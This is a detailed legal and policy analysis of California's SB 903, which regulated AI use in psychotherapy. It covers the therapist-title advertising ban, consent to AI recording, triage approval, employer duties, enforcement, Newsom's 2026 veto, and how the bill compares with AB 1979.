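The associations were largely right about the "Psychologist" character and had a plausible case about advertisements that promise to treat a disorder. They were least convincing about the "AI therapist". Existing law might prohibit that label, but a board would have to argue that it does, whereas SB 903 prohibited it explicitly. That difference is useful to a board deciding whether to act against a technology company, but it is much smaller than Padilla implied in his press releases.

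### What developers and therapists said

Few of the bill's opponents attacked the advertising ban. CalMatters reported that the opposition focused mostly on the limits in formal clinical settings. Robert Boykin of the technology trade group TechNet, for example, complained that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" for intake and screening tools. A ban on calling a chatbot a therapist would have had little effect on most of TechNet's members.

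The ban could have been more expensive for a small company with "therapist" in its name. In *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits*, Vargas (2026) interviewed Stephanie Levitt, a licensed therapist who co-founded a platform called AI Powered Therapist. Levitt said the platform was meant to help people between therapy sessions, not to replace their therapist. Its tools help users work through worrying thoughts, such as what a stressful text message might mean, and it has guidelines for recognizing when someone may need more help.

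The platform's name could mean either a human therapist who uses AI or a therapist that runs on AI. If the product was a companion chatbot, a board could have objected to the second meaning despite Levitt's explanation, because the ban did not require intent to replace a therapist. The obvious solution would have been to change the name, and the bill's other rules would then have governed what the tools could do.

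Joy Alafia, who leads the family therapists' association, defended the bill in Padilla's August press release, saying that clients trust "the human on the other side of that conversation". She warned that AI could worsen psychotic episodes or offer validation in place of real guidance.

Therapists also had a commercial interest in the ban. CalMatters reported that Padilla and the bill's supporters wanted to keep AI from displacing licensed professionals, as well as to protect consumers. Reserving the word "therapy" for human practitioners does some of both. The consumer argument is strongest when customers would otherwise think a chatbot has a clinician's training or duties. It is weaker when a product is honestly described and has good evidence that it works. The ban treated both cases the same way.

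## The final text: consent to AI recording and limits on session data

A human therapist may also use AI during sessions, usually software that listens and drafts the notes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave Mental Note AI and TherapyFuel as examples, and wrote that many such programs follow HIPAA's security and confidentiality standards.

The committee cited an American Psychiatric Association survey, published in April 2026, in which more than a quarter of psychiatrists used AI for note-taking, their most common use of it. The figure doesn't cover family therapists, social workers or counselors. It also doesn't separate psychiatrists who let AI listen to sessions from those who only used it to tidy up typed notes.

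The California Board of Behavioral Sciences held an online listening session about AI in November 2025. In a survey afterward, therapists expressed great interest in more legal and ethical guidance from the board.

### What the patient had to hear and agree to

Under section 4989.83(b) of the enrolled text on GovBuddy, nobody could use AI to record or transcribe a psychotherapy session, another psychotherapeutic communication, or triage or screening unless the patient first received notice and then consented. The notice could be spoken or written, and it had to cover both the use of AI and the tool's specific purpose. A legally authorized representative, such as a young child's parent, could receive the notice and consent on the patient's behalf.

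"To write a draft of my notes" would surely have been specific enough, but "to improve your care" probably would not.

The bill defined consent as a "clear, explicit affirmative act" that unambiguously communicated the person's agreement. The agreement had to be express, informed and voluntary. The patient could give it verbally or in writing, but the record had to document it either way, and the patient had to be able to revoke it. Three kinds of agreement did not count:

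- accepting general terms of use, or a similar document, that described AI alongside information unrelated to medical privacy;
- hovering over, muting, pausing or closing something on a screen;
- any agreement that someone obtained through deception.

The first exclusion was stricter in the April text, which ruled out documents that mixed AI with any "other unrelated information". In June, Padilla narrowed this to information unrelated to the privacy of medical information. A clinic could therefore have explained its AI recording in its medical privacy form, but not in a contract that also covered cancellation fees. The January draft would have required a separate consent form, according to the law firm Reed Smith's note *California lawmakers target AI mental health services with new bill*.

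The bill did not specify how often a therapist had to ask for consent. One agreement at the first appointment would probably have covered later sessions, as long as the purpose stayed the same. If the therapist later wanted to use the software to check the client's voice for signs of depression, she would have had to explain the new purpose and ask again.

The rule did not cover ordinary tape recorders because they do not use AI. California already makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so therapists already needed permission for most recordings. For AI recordings, the bill would have also required them to explain the AI and its purpose and to document the client's answer.

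The bill was less clear about couples therapy, because it referred only to "the patient or client". If one partner agreed and the other refused, the safe course was not to record, since the software would capture both voices.

### The right to refuse

Section 4989.83(c) provided that a patient who refused AI recording or transcription would not "surrender any of their rights to care". How much this protected a patient depended on what rights to care the patient had. A health plan that owed a member therapy could not have withheld it because the member refused. But a therapist in private practice generally has no duty to take on a new client, so she could probably have turned away a prospective client who refused.

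The section did not mention price or waiting time either. Suppose a clinic charged an extra $20 a session to clients who wanted a therapist to take notes by hand. A client who consented to AI recording to avoid the fee could have argued that the consent was not "voluntary", but the bill did not settle the question.

The April version of the clause protected patients who refused "the use of artificial intelligence" in general, but the final clause covered only recording and transcription. A client could still ask a therapist not to use an AI-written treatment plan, but the bill did not require the therapist to agree.

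### What needed no consent

In the spring, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences asked whether therapists would also need consent to use AI for administrative or supplementary support, because the April text was unclear on this point. In August, its staff concluded that the amended bill clearly required consent only for recording and transcribing.

A therapist could therefore have typed a summary of the session from memory and had AI turn it into a progress note without telling the client. She could probably have dictated the summary too, because the AI would be transcribing her account rather than the session. A licensed professional had to approve AI-written diagnoses and treatment plans, but the client did not.

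This was a narrow way to protect privacy, because a detailed summary can contain the same secrets as a recording and may go to the same software company. The strongest reason to treat recordings differently is that they capture everything said, including remarks a therapist would have left out of the notes.

This distinction matters for two of the complaints the board had already received. The therapist who used AI for notes against a client's wishes would have violated the bill if the AI worked from a recording or transcript of the session, but not if it worked from the therapist's own summary.

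Under the recording rule, a therapist who used AI to guide a session would have needed consent if the software transcribed the conversation, but not if the therapist typed questions into a chatbot while the client talked.

Psychologists' own board had already advised them to disclose their use of AI, whether or not they recorded anyone.

### Did AI triage need consent?

The bill's digest, a summary by the legislature's lawyers, described a broader rule than the bill contained. According to the digest, nobody could use AI "to triage or screen a person" for psychotherapy without notice and consent. The operative text required consent for AI to record or transcribe triage, but not for AI to perform it.

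The grammar of section 4989.83(b) leaves little doubt that "triage or screening" is one of the things that AI may not "record or transcribe" without consent, and the clause on refusal repeats this wording. Courts sometimes consult a bill's digest when a statute is unclear, but the digest is not part of the law.

The broader version of the consent requirement still spread. CalMatters reported in August that providers would need a patient's permission to use AI tools "to triage mental healthcare", and So gave a similar account the same day. The sponsors went further in their letter to the Assembly privacy committee, saying that patients had to consent whenever a therapist used AI for administrative or supplementary support. Taken literally, that would include billing software. Padilla's office was closer to the text when it described consent to "record or transcribe therapy sessions", although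 it left out recordings of triage.

The difference would have mattered to large providers. The National Union of Healthcare Workers had recently filed a complaint with state regulators alleging that Kaiser Permanente used an automated algorithm in mental health triage. If a provider used AI to sort patients by their answers to an online form, the digest's version would have required each patient's consent, while the actual text would have required a licensed professional's approval but not consent. If the AI first transcribed a telephone interview, the provider would have needed both.

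An intake chatbot is a harder case because the triage is done in writing and the system may save the whole exchange. A board could have treated this as using AI to record triage, and the clinic might have replied that an ordinary database saved the exchange. The clinic would have avoided this dispute by asking for consent on the first screen.

### The objection to verbal consent

Padilla dropped the requirement for written notice and consent in April, but his statement in the Assembly committee's July analysis still promised "clear written disclosure".

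The California Board of Behavioral Sciences wanted the bill to require written consent again. It argued that a signed form proves the patient knew about the AI and agreed to it, prevents misunderstandings, and gives investigators objective evidence if someone complains. Padilla did not make the change, and in August the board's staff noted that the concern "remains".

The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association preferred the looser rule. In a letter that the Senate privacy committee quoted in April, they thanked Padilla for amendments that addressed their concerns about consent, and warned that too many disclosure and documentation requirements would take time away from patients.

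For ongoing therapy, the board had the better argument. The usual evidence of verbal consent is a note by the therapist, who is also the person the client would be complaining about, so the note proves little if the client later denies agreeing. An electronic signature would take a minute and cover months of sessions. Verbal consent makes more sense for a telephone intake, where a caller in distress may not be able to open a form.

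Therapists could have reduced the problem themselves by asking for consent again once the recording had started, so that the client's answer was recorded. A much stricter bill proposed in Florida for 2026 called for written consent at least 24 hours before a recorded session.

### Records and model training

The first of two sentences about data in Section 4989.85 required any use of AI in psychotherapy records to comply with the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. The April text had cited only the Act's section on outside requests for therapy records, but the June text cited the whole Act.

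This changed almost nothing for therapists and clinics, because the Act already applied to them. It might have helped against a software company that claimed the Act did not apply to it. But the company could have replied that complying with a law means performing the duties the law already imposes, and that the Act imposed none on it.

The second sentence was the ban on using therapy data. Since June, it had covered sharing, selling, storing or training models on the data only when done "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law".

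Health privacy law already generally forbids a note-taking company from training a model on session transcripts that identify patients who never gave permission. The bill would have also made this a violation that a licensing board could pursue.

Training on session data might well be legal if the company first removed everything that could identify a patient, because HIPAA does not restrict properly de-identified data. The final text would not have changed that. The April text would have banned such training, even on transcripts that patients wanted to donate to train a better tool. Padilla had good reason to soften the April ban, but he could have kept a rule requiring companies to get a patient's permission before training on sessions.

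The consent rule might have limited training on session recordings more than the clause written for that purpose. A therapist had to disclose the tool's "specific purpose". If she said the software was for writing notes and the company also used the recordings to build new products, the client could have argued that the consent was not informed. The company could have replied that training was its own purpose, not the tool's. A careful therapist would have checked the contract for such uses and told the client about them.

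The bill set no deadline for deleting recordings, so a company could have kept them for as long as other laws and its contract with the therapist allowed.

### Example: a first appointment

Suppose a family therapist uses software that records her sessions, transcribes them and drafts her progress notes. Before turning it on at a new client's first appointment, she says, "I'd like to use an AI program to record and transcribe our sessions so that it can draft my notes. I check every draft. You can say no, or change your mind later, and I'll still see you."

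Her first sentence contains everything the notice had to include. The bill did not expressly require her to mention the rights to refuse or withdraw, but leaving these rights out would have made it easier to question whether the client's agreement was informed and voluntary.

The client says, "Sure, that's fine." This would have met the bill's requirement for verbal or written consent, but a nod or silence while she started the software would not. She then writes in his record that she told him AI would record and transcribe sessions to draft her notes, and that he agreed verbally. The bill required her to document only his consent, but a note of what she told him would help if he later said he had misunderstood.

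In the fourth session, the client wants to talk about his brother's arrest and asks his therapist to stop recording. The bill set out no procedure for withdrawing consent, so his request would have been enough, and she would have had to turn the software off at once. She should also note the withdrawal so that nobody at the practice turns the software on again next week. He could agree to resume recording after they have discussed the arrest, or refuse it for good.

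If the software had not yet transcribed the third session, she probably could not have had it do so, because transcribing the recording then would have been a new use of AI without consent. The bill did not require her to delete the earlier recordings or the notes based on them. She could also have typed her own summary of the conversation about his brother and used the same software to turn it into a progress note, without asking him again.

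## The final text: who was responsible and how it would be enforced

Section 4989.84(c) and (d) of the enrolled text on GovBuddy divided responsibility for software that broke the bill's rules between the therapist who used it and the employer who bought it. A therapist who works for a clinic seldom chooses its software, so the fault might lie with the therapist, the employer, or both.

### Therapists and their employers

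A licensed professional who used AI in psychotherapy, triage or screening had to use it in a way that was "clinically appropriate" and complied with the bill. The professional was also responsible for how anyone they supervised used it. The bill counted trainees as licensed professionals too, so if a psychologist's trainee filed an AI-written diagnosis without reading it, both of them could have been held responsible.

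An employer that "required or authorized" the AI had to deploy it in compliance with the bill and direct its professionals to use it in compliance. The same duties applied to a "contracting entity", such as an online platform that pays freelance therapists by the session. The bill did not specify what directing them involved, but a written policy would probably have been enough, since nothing in the bill required an employer to train its staff or check that they followed the policy.

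Until July, if an employer had required or authorized a tool, the bill only required the therapist to use it in a clinically appropriate way. The Assembly privacy committee wanted people to be responsible "for their own conduct and that of individuals under their supervision", so its amendments made therapists responsible for complying with the bill regardless of who had chosen the tool. That was reasonable for a therapist who misused a good tool, but unfair to one whose employer insisted on a tool that nobody could use lawfully.

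Unlike AB 489, neither subdivision mentioned the software's developer. A board could still have argued that a developer had "allowed" AI to do something that needed approval, because that rule applied to any corporation. The developer would have replied that the clinic decided how to use the product.

### The August shield for professionals

On 21 August Padilla added a paragraph that protected licensed professionals from discipline if all of these conditions were met:

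- The employer or contracting entity had "expressly or effectively" required the tool.
- The violation resulted "solely" from a feature, configuration, function or other element of the tool.
- The professional had no control over that element.

A clinic might "effectively" require a tool by building it into the only records system its therapists can use, even if no policy requires them to use it. The shield would not have applied to tools the employer merely permitted. The employer would still have had to deploy those tools lawfully, but therapists could have refused to use them, which is presumably why the shield was narrower than the employer's duties.

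Under the paragraph's last sentence, a professional's required use of a tool did not count as a cause of the violation. Without that sentence, a board could have argued that no violation results solely from software, because somebody has to use it.

The Senate floor analysis for the final vote, which CalMatters publishes, described a much broader shield than the bill's text provides. It said the amendments would prevent action against licensees "for actions undertaken by AI". That description would excuse a therapist who approved a wrong diagnosis without reading it, but the text would not, because the therapist was responsible for failing to read it.

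The shield also applied only to discipline and enforcement "under this chapter". A board could still have used its ordinary powers against a negligent therapist, and an injured patient could still have sued for malpractice.

### Example: a triage tool with no approval step

Suppose a clinic requires its therapists to use an intake program. The program asks new patients about their symptoms, then books each one a same-day crisis call or an appointment within two weeks, or puts them on a six-week waiting list. Therapists can see the results, but the program gives them no way to approve, change or delay a booking. One patient types that he has barely eaten or slept for days, and the program puts him on the waiting list.

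The program has carried out triage without a licensed professional's review and approval, which section 4989.84(b) prohibited. The clinic is responsible because it deployed a program that could not comply. A memo telling therapists to review every booking before it takes effect would not help the clinic, because the program makes that review impossible.

The shield would protect the therapist because the clinic required the program, she cannot add an approval step, and the violation results from the lack of one. The bill specifically mentioned elements of a tool that prevent a professional from complying.

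The therapist could lose that protection if the program had a setting that held bookings for approval and she could turn it on herself, because the problem would then be within her control. She would still be protected if only the clinic's IT manager could change the setting.

Suppose the clinic adds an approval button but expects its therapist to approve 120 bookings an hour. If she clicks through them without reading, the violation no longer results solely from the software. She could blame the quota, but a quota is a management policy and probably not an "element" of an AI tool. This gap is serious because an employer determined to save money could easily add a button and leave its therapists no time to use it properly.

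She could also face discipline if she saw the patient's answers and left him on the waiting list. The shield would prevent discipline under SB 903 for the missing approval step, but her board could still ask whether a competent therapist would have called him.

In the original version of the example, only the clinic is at fault, and the licensing boards would have had far less power over it than over the therapist.

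### What a licensing board could do

Section 4989.86 left enforcement to the "appropriate" licensing board or enforcement agency, which could use injunctions, restraining orders and any other remedy it already had.

#### License holders

A board's strongest power over a therapist is its control of the license. It can revoke or suspend the license, or put the therapist on probation. SB 903 did not list these penalties, so a board would have had to use the existing statute for the therapist's profession to impose them on a therapist who violated the bill.

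#### Companies without a license

A board cannot suspend a license that a company does not have. Its main option would have been to go to court under section 125.5 of the Business and Professions Code. According to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a board may petition the superior court in the county where "any person" has violated, or is about to violate, a law that the board enforces. The board first needs the approval of the Director of Consumer Affairs, who heads the department to which the boards belong. The court can then order the person to:

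- stop the conduct;
- make restitution to people whom the violation injured;
- reimburse the board for its investigation.

The legislature last amended section 125.5 in 1982, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 125.5* (2026), but the words "any person" should cover a software company. SB 903 referred to the section only for injunctions and restraining orders. Restitution was probably also available, because the bill preserved existing remedies. Customers of an unlawful "AI therapist" might therefore have recovered their subscription fees.

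The bill set no fine of its own because Padilla had removed the January draft's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A company that a board caught for the first time could therefore have stopped the violation, paid any refunds and investigation costs the court ordered, and owed nothing more under the bill. A court could have punished it for contempt only if it then disobeyed an order.

Other laws provide fines in some cases. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can fine a company up to $5,000 for unlicensed practice, if it can show that the AI's actions counted as practice. False advertising carries a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. The Attorney General and local government lawyers bring those cases, so a licensing board would have to persuade one of them to act. The false advertising penalty applies much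 more clearly to a company that invents clinical evidence for its chatbot than to one that accurately describes an effective product as therapy, although SB 903 would have banned both advertisements.

Attorney General Rob Bonta suggested another approach in the 2025 advisory that the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions quoted. He wrote that using AI to override licensed providers' decisions about what patients need may violate California's ban on the practice of medicine by corporations, and may also be an "unlawful" or "unfair" business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The clinic in the example might face such a claim if a psychiatrist ordered an urgent appointment and the program kept the patient on the waiting list.

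#### Private lawsuits

Unlike SB 243, the bill gave individuals no right to sue over a violation. The patient on the waiting list could not have sued under SB 903 merely because no professional had approved his triage, but he could have complained to a board or, if the delay harmed him, sued for negligence. A customer who had paid for an unlawfully advertised chatbot might have been able to sue to recover the money under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers people who lose money through an unlawful business practice.

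#### Regulations

The boards could also have adopted regulations to implement the bill, the obvious way to explain "review and approval", but the bill did not require them to do so or to coordinate with each other. The Board of Psychology might have required psychologists to approve each triage result while the Board of Behavioral Sciences let social workers approve results in batches. A clinic that employed both would then have needed two procedures for the same software.

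### The reference to "existing crimes"

The bill contained no criminal penalty, although its digest said that it would expand "the scope of existing crimes", which could suggest that a therapist might have gone to jail for forgetting to document a client's consent.

The digest mentioned two kinds of existing crime, one of which is violating the statutes that govern the mental health professions. For example, Justia's *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 2970-2971* (2005) shows that violating "any of the provisions of this chapter" was a misdemeanor under the psychology statute, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both. But SB 903 would have created a separate chapter, so breaking its rules would not automatically have violated the psychology chapter.

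The other crime, a harmful breach of the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, is more relevant. SB 903's rule on therapy records could have made more conduct criminal if it extended the Act to people not already covered. The sentence about crimes first appeared in April, in the version that also introduced the reference to the Act.

The sentence's purpose was mainly budgetary. The California Constitution requires the state to reimburse local governments for certain costs that new state laws impose on them, but makes an exception for costs that result from creating or changing a crime. Section 2 of the bill relied on that exception, so counties would have had to pay for any resulting prosecutions themselves.

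### Employers and chatbots that fit no board

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill's aims but worried that it did not make clear who would enforce parts of it. Besides the uncertainty about chatbots that name no profession, the board wrote in its August analysis of the 2 July text that it was unclear who would have authority over an employer that required or authorized unlawful AI, or where the resources for those cases would come from.

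The board raised the problem of jurisdiction in May, and its staff noted in August that Padilla had still not addressed it. The 21 August amendments then let the Director of Consumer Affairs, or a designee, choose the appropriate board or agency when jurisdiction was unclear.

This mostly solved the problem with chatbots. If an app treated depression without claiming to be any kind of professional, the Director could have assigned the case to the Board of Psychology, and the app's maker would have found it harder to argue that the case belonged elsewhere. The bill set no criteria or deadline for assigning cases, but a department that received many of them would probably have developed a routine.

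The amendment helped less with employers. The Director could have decided which board would pursue the clinic with the faulty intake program, but that board would have had no more power over the clinic than before. The state's Department of Public Health licenses hospitals and many clinics, and it might have counted as an "enforcement agency". But the bill did not define the term or say whether the Director of one department could assign work to another. A private group of therapists may have no facility license that an agency could act against.

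The shield made this weakness more important. Before August, a board could at least have disciplined a therapist who used an employer's unlawful tool, though that would have been unfair. The shield rightly prevented this, but Padilla added no new penalty for the employer. A modest fine would have fixed the problem.

### The cost of enforcement

The Board of Behavioral Sciences estimated that the bill could increase complaints about its licensees by 5%, or 150 a year, and asked for one permanent half-time analyst to handle them. Only a few complaints in the previous year had involved AI in therapy, so the estimate was a guess about how quickly its use, and complaints about it, would grow.

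A half-time employee works about 1,040 hours a year before holidays and sick leave, which comes to roughly seven hours per complaint:

1,040 ÷ 150 ≈ 6.9

That may be enough to find out whether a therapist obtained consent before recording a session, but it is not enough to investigate how a technology company designed its chatbot. The board acknowledged that it could not fully estimate the cost of cases involving employers or unclear jurisdiction, and its request for staff covered only complaints about licensees.

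The Medical Board of California expected "minor and absorbable" costs for enforcement and communication, but warned of possible "major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction. The Board of Psychology expected more complaints, at a minor cost, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's estimates in the Senate floor analysis.

In May the Senate Appropriations Committee had called the cost to the boards unknown but "potentially significant", plus one-time costs for any board that wrote regulations. The money would have come from the boards' special funds, which come mostly from license holders' fees, so therapists would have paid for lawsuits against AI companies. Section 125.5 lets a court order a losing company to reimburse the board's investigation expenses, but it does not mention the cost of the lawsuit itself.

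The only remedy the bill specifically named was an injunction. It was the most important remedy for unlicensed companies, but also the one the Medical Board was least sure it could afford.

### Could a board stop an out-of-state chatbot company?

Some of the best-known chatbot companies, including OpenAI, are in California, where a board could have sued them. It would have been harder to take action against a company in another state or country that sells an "AI therapist" to Californians through an app store.

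Earlier versions of the bill banned offering therapy "to the public in this state" without a licensed professional. The June ban on advertising chatbots as therapy did not contain those words, but a court would almost certainly have applied it to advertisements aimed at Californians. A company would have had trouble arguing that California's courts had no authority over it if it sold subscriptions to thousands of people in the state, but less trouble if it ran a free website that a few Californians happened to find.

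Advertising would have been the easiest violation to prove, because an investigator could have saved a copy of the app store listing and shown it to a judge. An established American company would probably have changed the listing as soon as a board wrote to it, because removing the word "therapist" costs less than a lawsuit.

The rules on treatment would have been much harder to enforce. A board would have had to show that the company was using AI in connection with psychotherapy or triage, and that no licensed professional had approved what the AI did. Most of the evidence would have been in the company's records, possibly in another state. The company would also have argued that its chatbot was a general-purpose product or a wellness app, and the bill's definitions gave it a reasonable chance of winning.

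If the company employed California therapists to approve the AI's work, their boards could have questioned them and disciplined any who approved it carelessly. But if the company required them to use software that gave them no opportunity to approve anything, the shield would have protected them, and the boards would have had to pursue the company instead.

A small company abroad, with no staff or money in the United States, could have ignored a California injunction. Even if the app store removed its product, the company could have released it again under another name. The board would then have needed the Director's approval for another petition and had to spend more of its licensees' money on it.

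## August to December 2026: passage, veto and the rules that apply instead

SB 903 passed almost unanimously, but the governor vetoed it a month later, so no licensing board had to test the powers it would have granted.

### The final votes

In August the bill first had to get off the suspense file, where the Assembly Appropriations Committee holds costly bills and decides on them together. The committee put it there on 5 August and released it on 13 August by 13–0, according to LegiScan's *Mental health professionals*. Just before Padilla made his last amendments on 21 August, the Assembly suspended one of its own rules by 55 votes to 17. The 17 noes were the most in any vote on the bill, but they were cast on a procedural question, so they are weak evidence of what members thought of AI therapy.

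The Assembly passed the bill 74–1 on 30 August, with four members absent. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40–0 the next day.

The official Assembly vote was 74–1, but Senator Steve Padilla's office reported it as 71–4 in its press release on final passage. Both counts total 75, and Assembly members can change their votes after a roll call if the outcome stays the same, so three members may have switched from no to yes after the office got its figures.

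### Supporters and opponents

The four sponsors supported the bill throughout. In Padilla's August release, Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association said the bill balanced consumer protection against access to tools that help trained staff. Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association said in the same release that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" that therapy needs.

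The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which regulates therapists in the state, was more guarded. *Mental Health Professionals* (2026), its analysis of the July text, gave the board's position as "support if amended". The August amendments partly met one of its requests by letting the Director of Consumer Affairs assign cases when jurisdiction was unclear. They did not restore written consent or clearly allow supervised skills apps.

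The main opponents were the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The California Hospital Association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026) lists its position in May as "oppose unless amended", which means it offered to drop its opposition if the bill's author made the changes it wanted.

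Padilla made many of the changes that the hospital and doctors' associations had asked for, ending with the August exemption for routine questionnaires. The Senate still listed both associations as opponents on 1 October. Such lists can be out of date, but there is no sign that the August changes led either association to drop its opposition, and they did little to address the associations' main complaint about triage.

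### Newsom's veto

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. He had until 30 September to sign or veto it, and any bill on which he did neither would have become law without his signature, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. He vetoed SB 903 on 30 September.

In his veto message, which CalMatters reproduces, the governor objected that the bill was too broad, partly because its definition of psychotherapy services would cover general-purpose AI systems not designed or deployed to deliver therapy. The narrower reading of the enrolled text, under which coverage depends on what the provider is offering, is more convincing.

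The objection is much stronger as a criticism of the drafting. Without an explicit exclusion for general-purpose systems, a company would have had to guess how a board might read the definition, and could have faced an injunction if it guessed wrong.

Newsom also objected that the bill would have required a professional to directly approve "routine screening determinations". His description was accurate, even after the August exemption for questionnaires.

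Whether this justified a veto depends on which mistake seems worse. Requiring approval protects a patient whom the software wrongly sends to the back of the line, but it delays help for one whom the software correctly identifies as being in danger. A new bill could let AI move a patient forward without approval but require approval to move one back. Even that would not be perfectly safe, because every patient who moves forward pushes someone else back.

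The bill's provision on companion chatbots banned only advertising or purporting to offer therapy through them, so Newsom was wrong that the bill banned their use in psychotherapy. His mistake is understandable, because several official summaries had described the bill similarly.

In his veto message, Newsom invited further work on preserving professional judgment without the bill's full set of requirements, according to *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic column by Azra Bihorac.

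Labor leaders were mostly pleased with Newsom's decisions on AI that day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that he had signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pressed for. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare and demand human oversight".

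### The end of the session

The bill had passed with 40 votes in the Senate and 74 in the Assembly, more than the two-thirds majorities of 27 and 54 needed to override the veto. But California legislators who vote for a bill rarely vote to override a governor's veto of it. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported in an earlier year that the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

LegiScan records no override vote on SB 903. In early December the CalMatters Digital Democracy website still listed consideration of the veto as "pending", but the Legislature can no longer override it. Under the California Constitution, the two-year session ended at midnight on 30 November, and unfinished bills expired with it.

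Reviving SB 903 will therefore require a new bill in the legislature that first meets on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it. The next governor may not share Newsom's objections, but it would be sensible to fix the definition and the screening rule anyway.

### AB 1979 and clinicians' judgment

Newsom did sign AB 1979, a broader bill on AI in health care by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who also wrote AB 489. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, an article from Paubox, which sells secure email to health care providers. That is the normal starting date for a California statute signed in 2026.

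As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the new law does three main things:

- Health facilities that use clinical decision support must make reasonable efforts to let licensed clinicians judge each case for themselves.
- AI may not independently perform functions that the law reserves to a license holder.
- Health care chatbots come under California's medical confidentiality law.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Suppose a clinic's program recommends six therapy sessions for a man with panic disorder, but his therapist thinks he needs twelve. The clinic may show her the recommendation, but it must take reasonable steps to let her reach her own conclusion. If the program blocked a seventh session, the clinic would struggle to show that it had taken those steps.

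AB 1979 goes further than SB 903 in one respect. If a clinic expected a therapist to approve 120 AI decisions an hour, a board could ask whether the clinic had taken reasonable steps to preserve her judgment.

AB 1979's rule on reserved functions applies only to work that legally requires a license, and only when AI does that work "independently". Padilla removed the similar word "independent" from SB 903 in July, but under AB 1979 a clinic may still be able to argue that, because a therapist chose the settings, its software did not act independently.

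Bonta's bill had also become narrower before it passed. Earlier versions banned using AI to replace a license holder's "professional judgement", and staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) worried that this might conflict with SB 903, which allowed some uses of AI in therapy. By August the staff thought amendments had dealt with the problem. The board's analysis also recorded a complaint that the bill did not distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. The version Newsom signed seems to make that distinction, because it requires facilities to protect judgment where AI informs care and makes it unlawful for AI to take over a licensed function.

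Licensing boards enforce the law, and violations by physicians go to the Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart, according to Paubox. This could repeat a problem in SB 903, because the duty to preserve judgment falls on facilities, while the boards' strongest powers are over individual clinicians. The duty probably does not apply to a therapist in solo practice, who has no employer to overrule her.

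On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical decision support. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected because the bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The bill would also have limited a legal defense based on a clinician's failure to override AI, a provision his message did not discuss.

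Bihorac criticizes the result for assigning judgment to the clinician without settling what happens when using it means resisting a system the institution has bought. That criticism seems right. A therapist who loses her job after rejecting too many of the program's recommendations can cite AB 1979 as evidence that she was entitled to reject them, but she would probably have to rely on general employment law to get her job back.

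### SB 903's duties compared with existing law

The table compares the main duties in SB 903 with the California rules that apply from 1 January 2027.

| Duty in SB 903 | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in therapy only as support, apart from approved uses | AB 1979's ban on AI independently performing licensed functions | A general limit on AI in therapy |
| Get approval for AI's therapeutic decisions, diagnoses and treatment plans | The same ban, and ordinary professional standards | Approval of each decision, diagnosis and plan |
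| Get approval for AI's therapeutic conversations with clients | AB 3030's disclaimers, SB 243's notices and suicide protocol, and AB 1979 where the conversation requires a license | Explicit approval by a professional |
| Get approval for emotion detection | No direct equivalent | The whole duty |
| Get approval for triage or screening | AB 1979, if the task requires a license | Approval of other automated sorting |
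| Do not advertise companion chatbots as therapy | AB 489's rules on titles, licensing law and false advertising law | An explicit ban on the label "AI therapist" |
| Get informed consent to AI recording | The general law on recording confidential conversations | Notice of the AI and its purpose, and a record of consent |
| Do not take away a patient's rights to care for refusing AI recording | No direct equivalent | The whole duty |
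| Keep therapy data confidential | The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, extended by AB 1979 | Very little |
| Deploy lawful tools and direct staff to use them lawfully | AB 1979's duty to preserve judgment | The wider duty on employers, and the shield for therapists |

#### Decisions and triage

Diagnosis is the easiest case because diagnosing a mental disorder requires a license, so a clinic that lets AI do it alone will violate AB 1979. The two laws differ most when a therapist is present but barely involved. Compliance with SB 903 would have depended on whether the therapist had reviewed and approved the particular diagnosis, while compliance with AB 1979 depends on whether the AI acted independently. A clinic can say that it didn't if the therapist could have stepped in.

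It is less clear whether triage requires a license. A receptionist with a script can ask callers about their symptoms and put urgent cases through to a counselor, which suggests that some sorting does not. Judging from a patient's answers whether he can safely wait six weeks looks much more like clinical work. The intake program that puts a man on the waiting list although he has barely eaten or slept for days might therefore violate AB 1979, but a board would first have to prove that the program was doing a licensed professional's job. Under SB 903, the board would only have had to show that nobody approved the result.

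Another new law, SB 503, may help with triage software that treats some groups of patients worse than others. According to Nonalgorithmic, it requires AI developers and deployers to identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased impact, and deployers must keep monitoring for them. If a clinic's program kept giving Spanish speakers later appointments than equally ill English speakers, that could be the kind of problem the law is meant to reveal. A program that made dangerous mistakes equally often with all groups would still pass a check for bias.

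AB 1979 probably does not cover emotion detection by itself. Recognizing that someone sounds sad does not require a license, so software that does this is not performing a licensed function until someone uses its finding as a diagnosis. A clinic can run the software on clients' voices without having a professional approve its output, subject to the usual privacy rules.

#### Recording and refusal

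A therapist who wants to record a session still needs everyone's consent, but she can get it with much less explanation than SB 903 would have required. Asking "Do you mind if I record this?" might satisfy the recording law, even if the client doesn't know that a software company will process the recording or that AI will write the notes. The client could later argue that they agreed to the recording but not to sharing it with the company. SB 903 would have largely avoided this dispute by requiring the therapist to mention the AI at the start.

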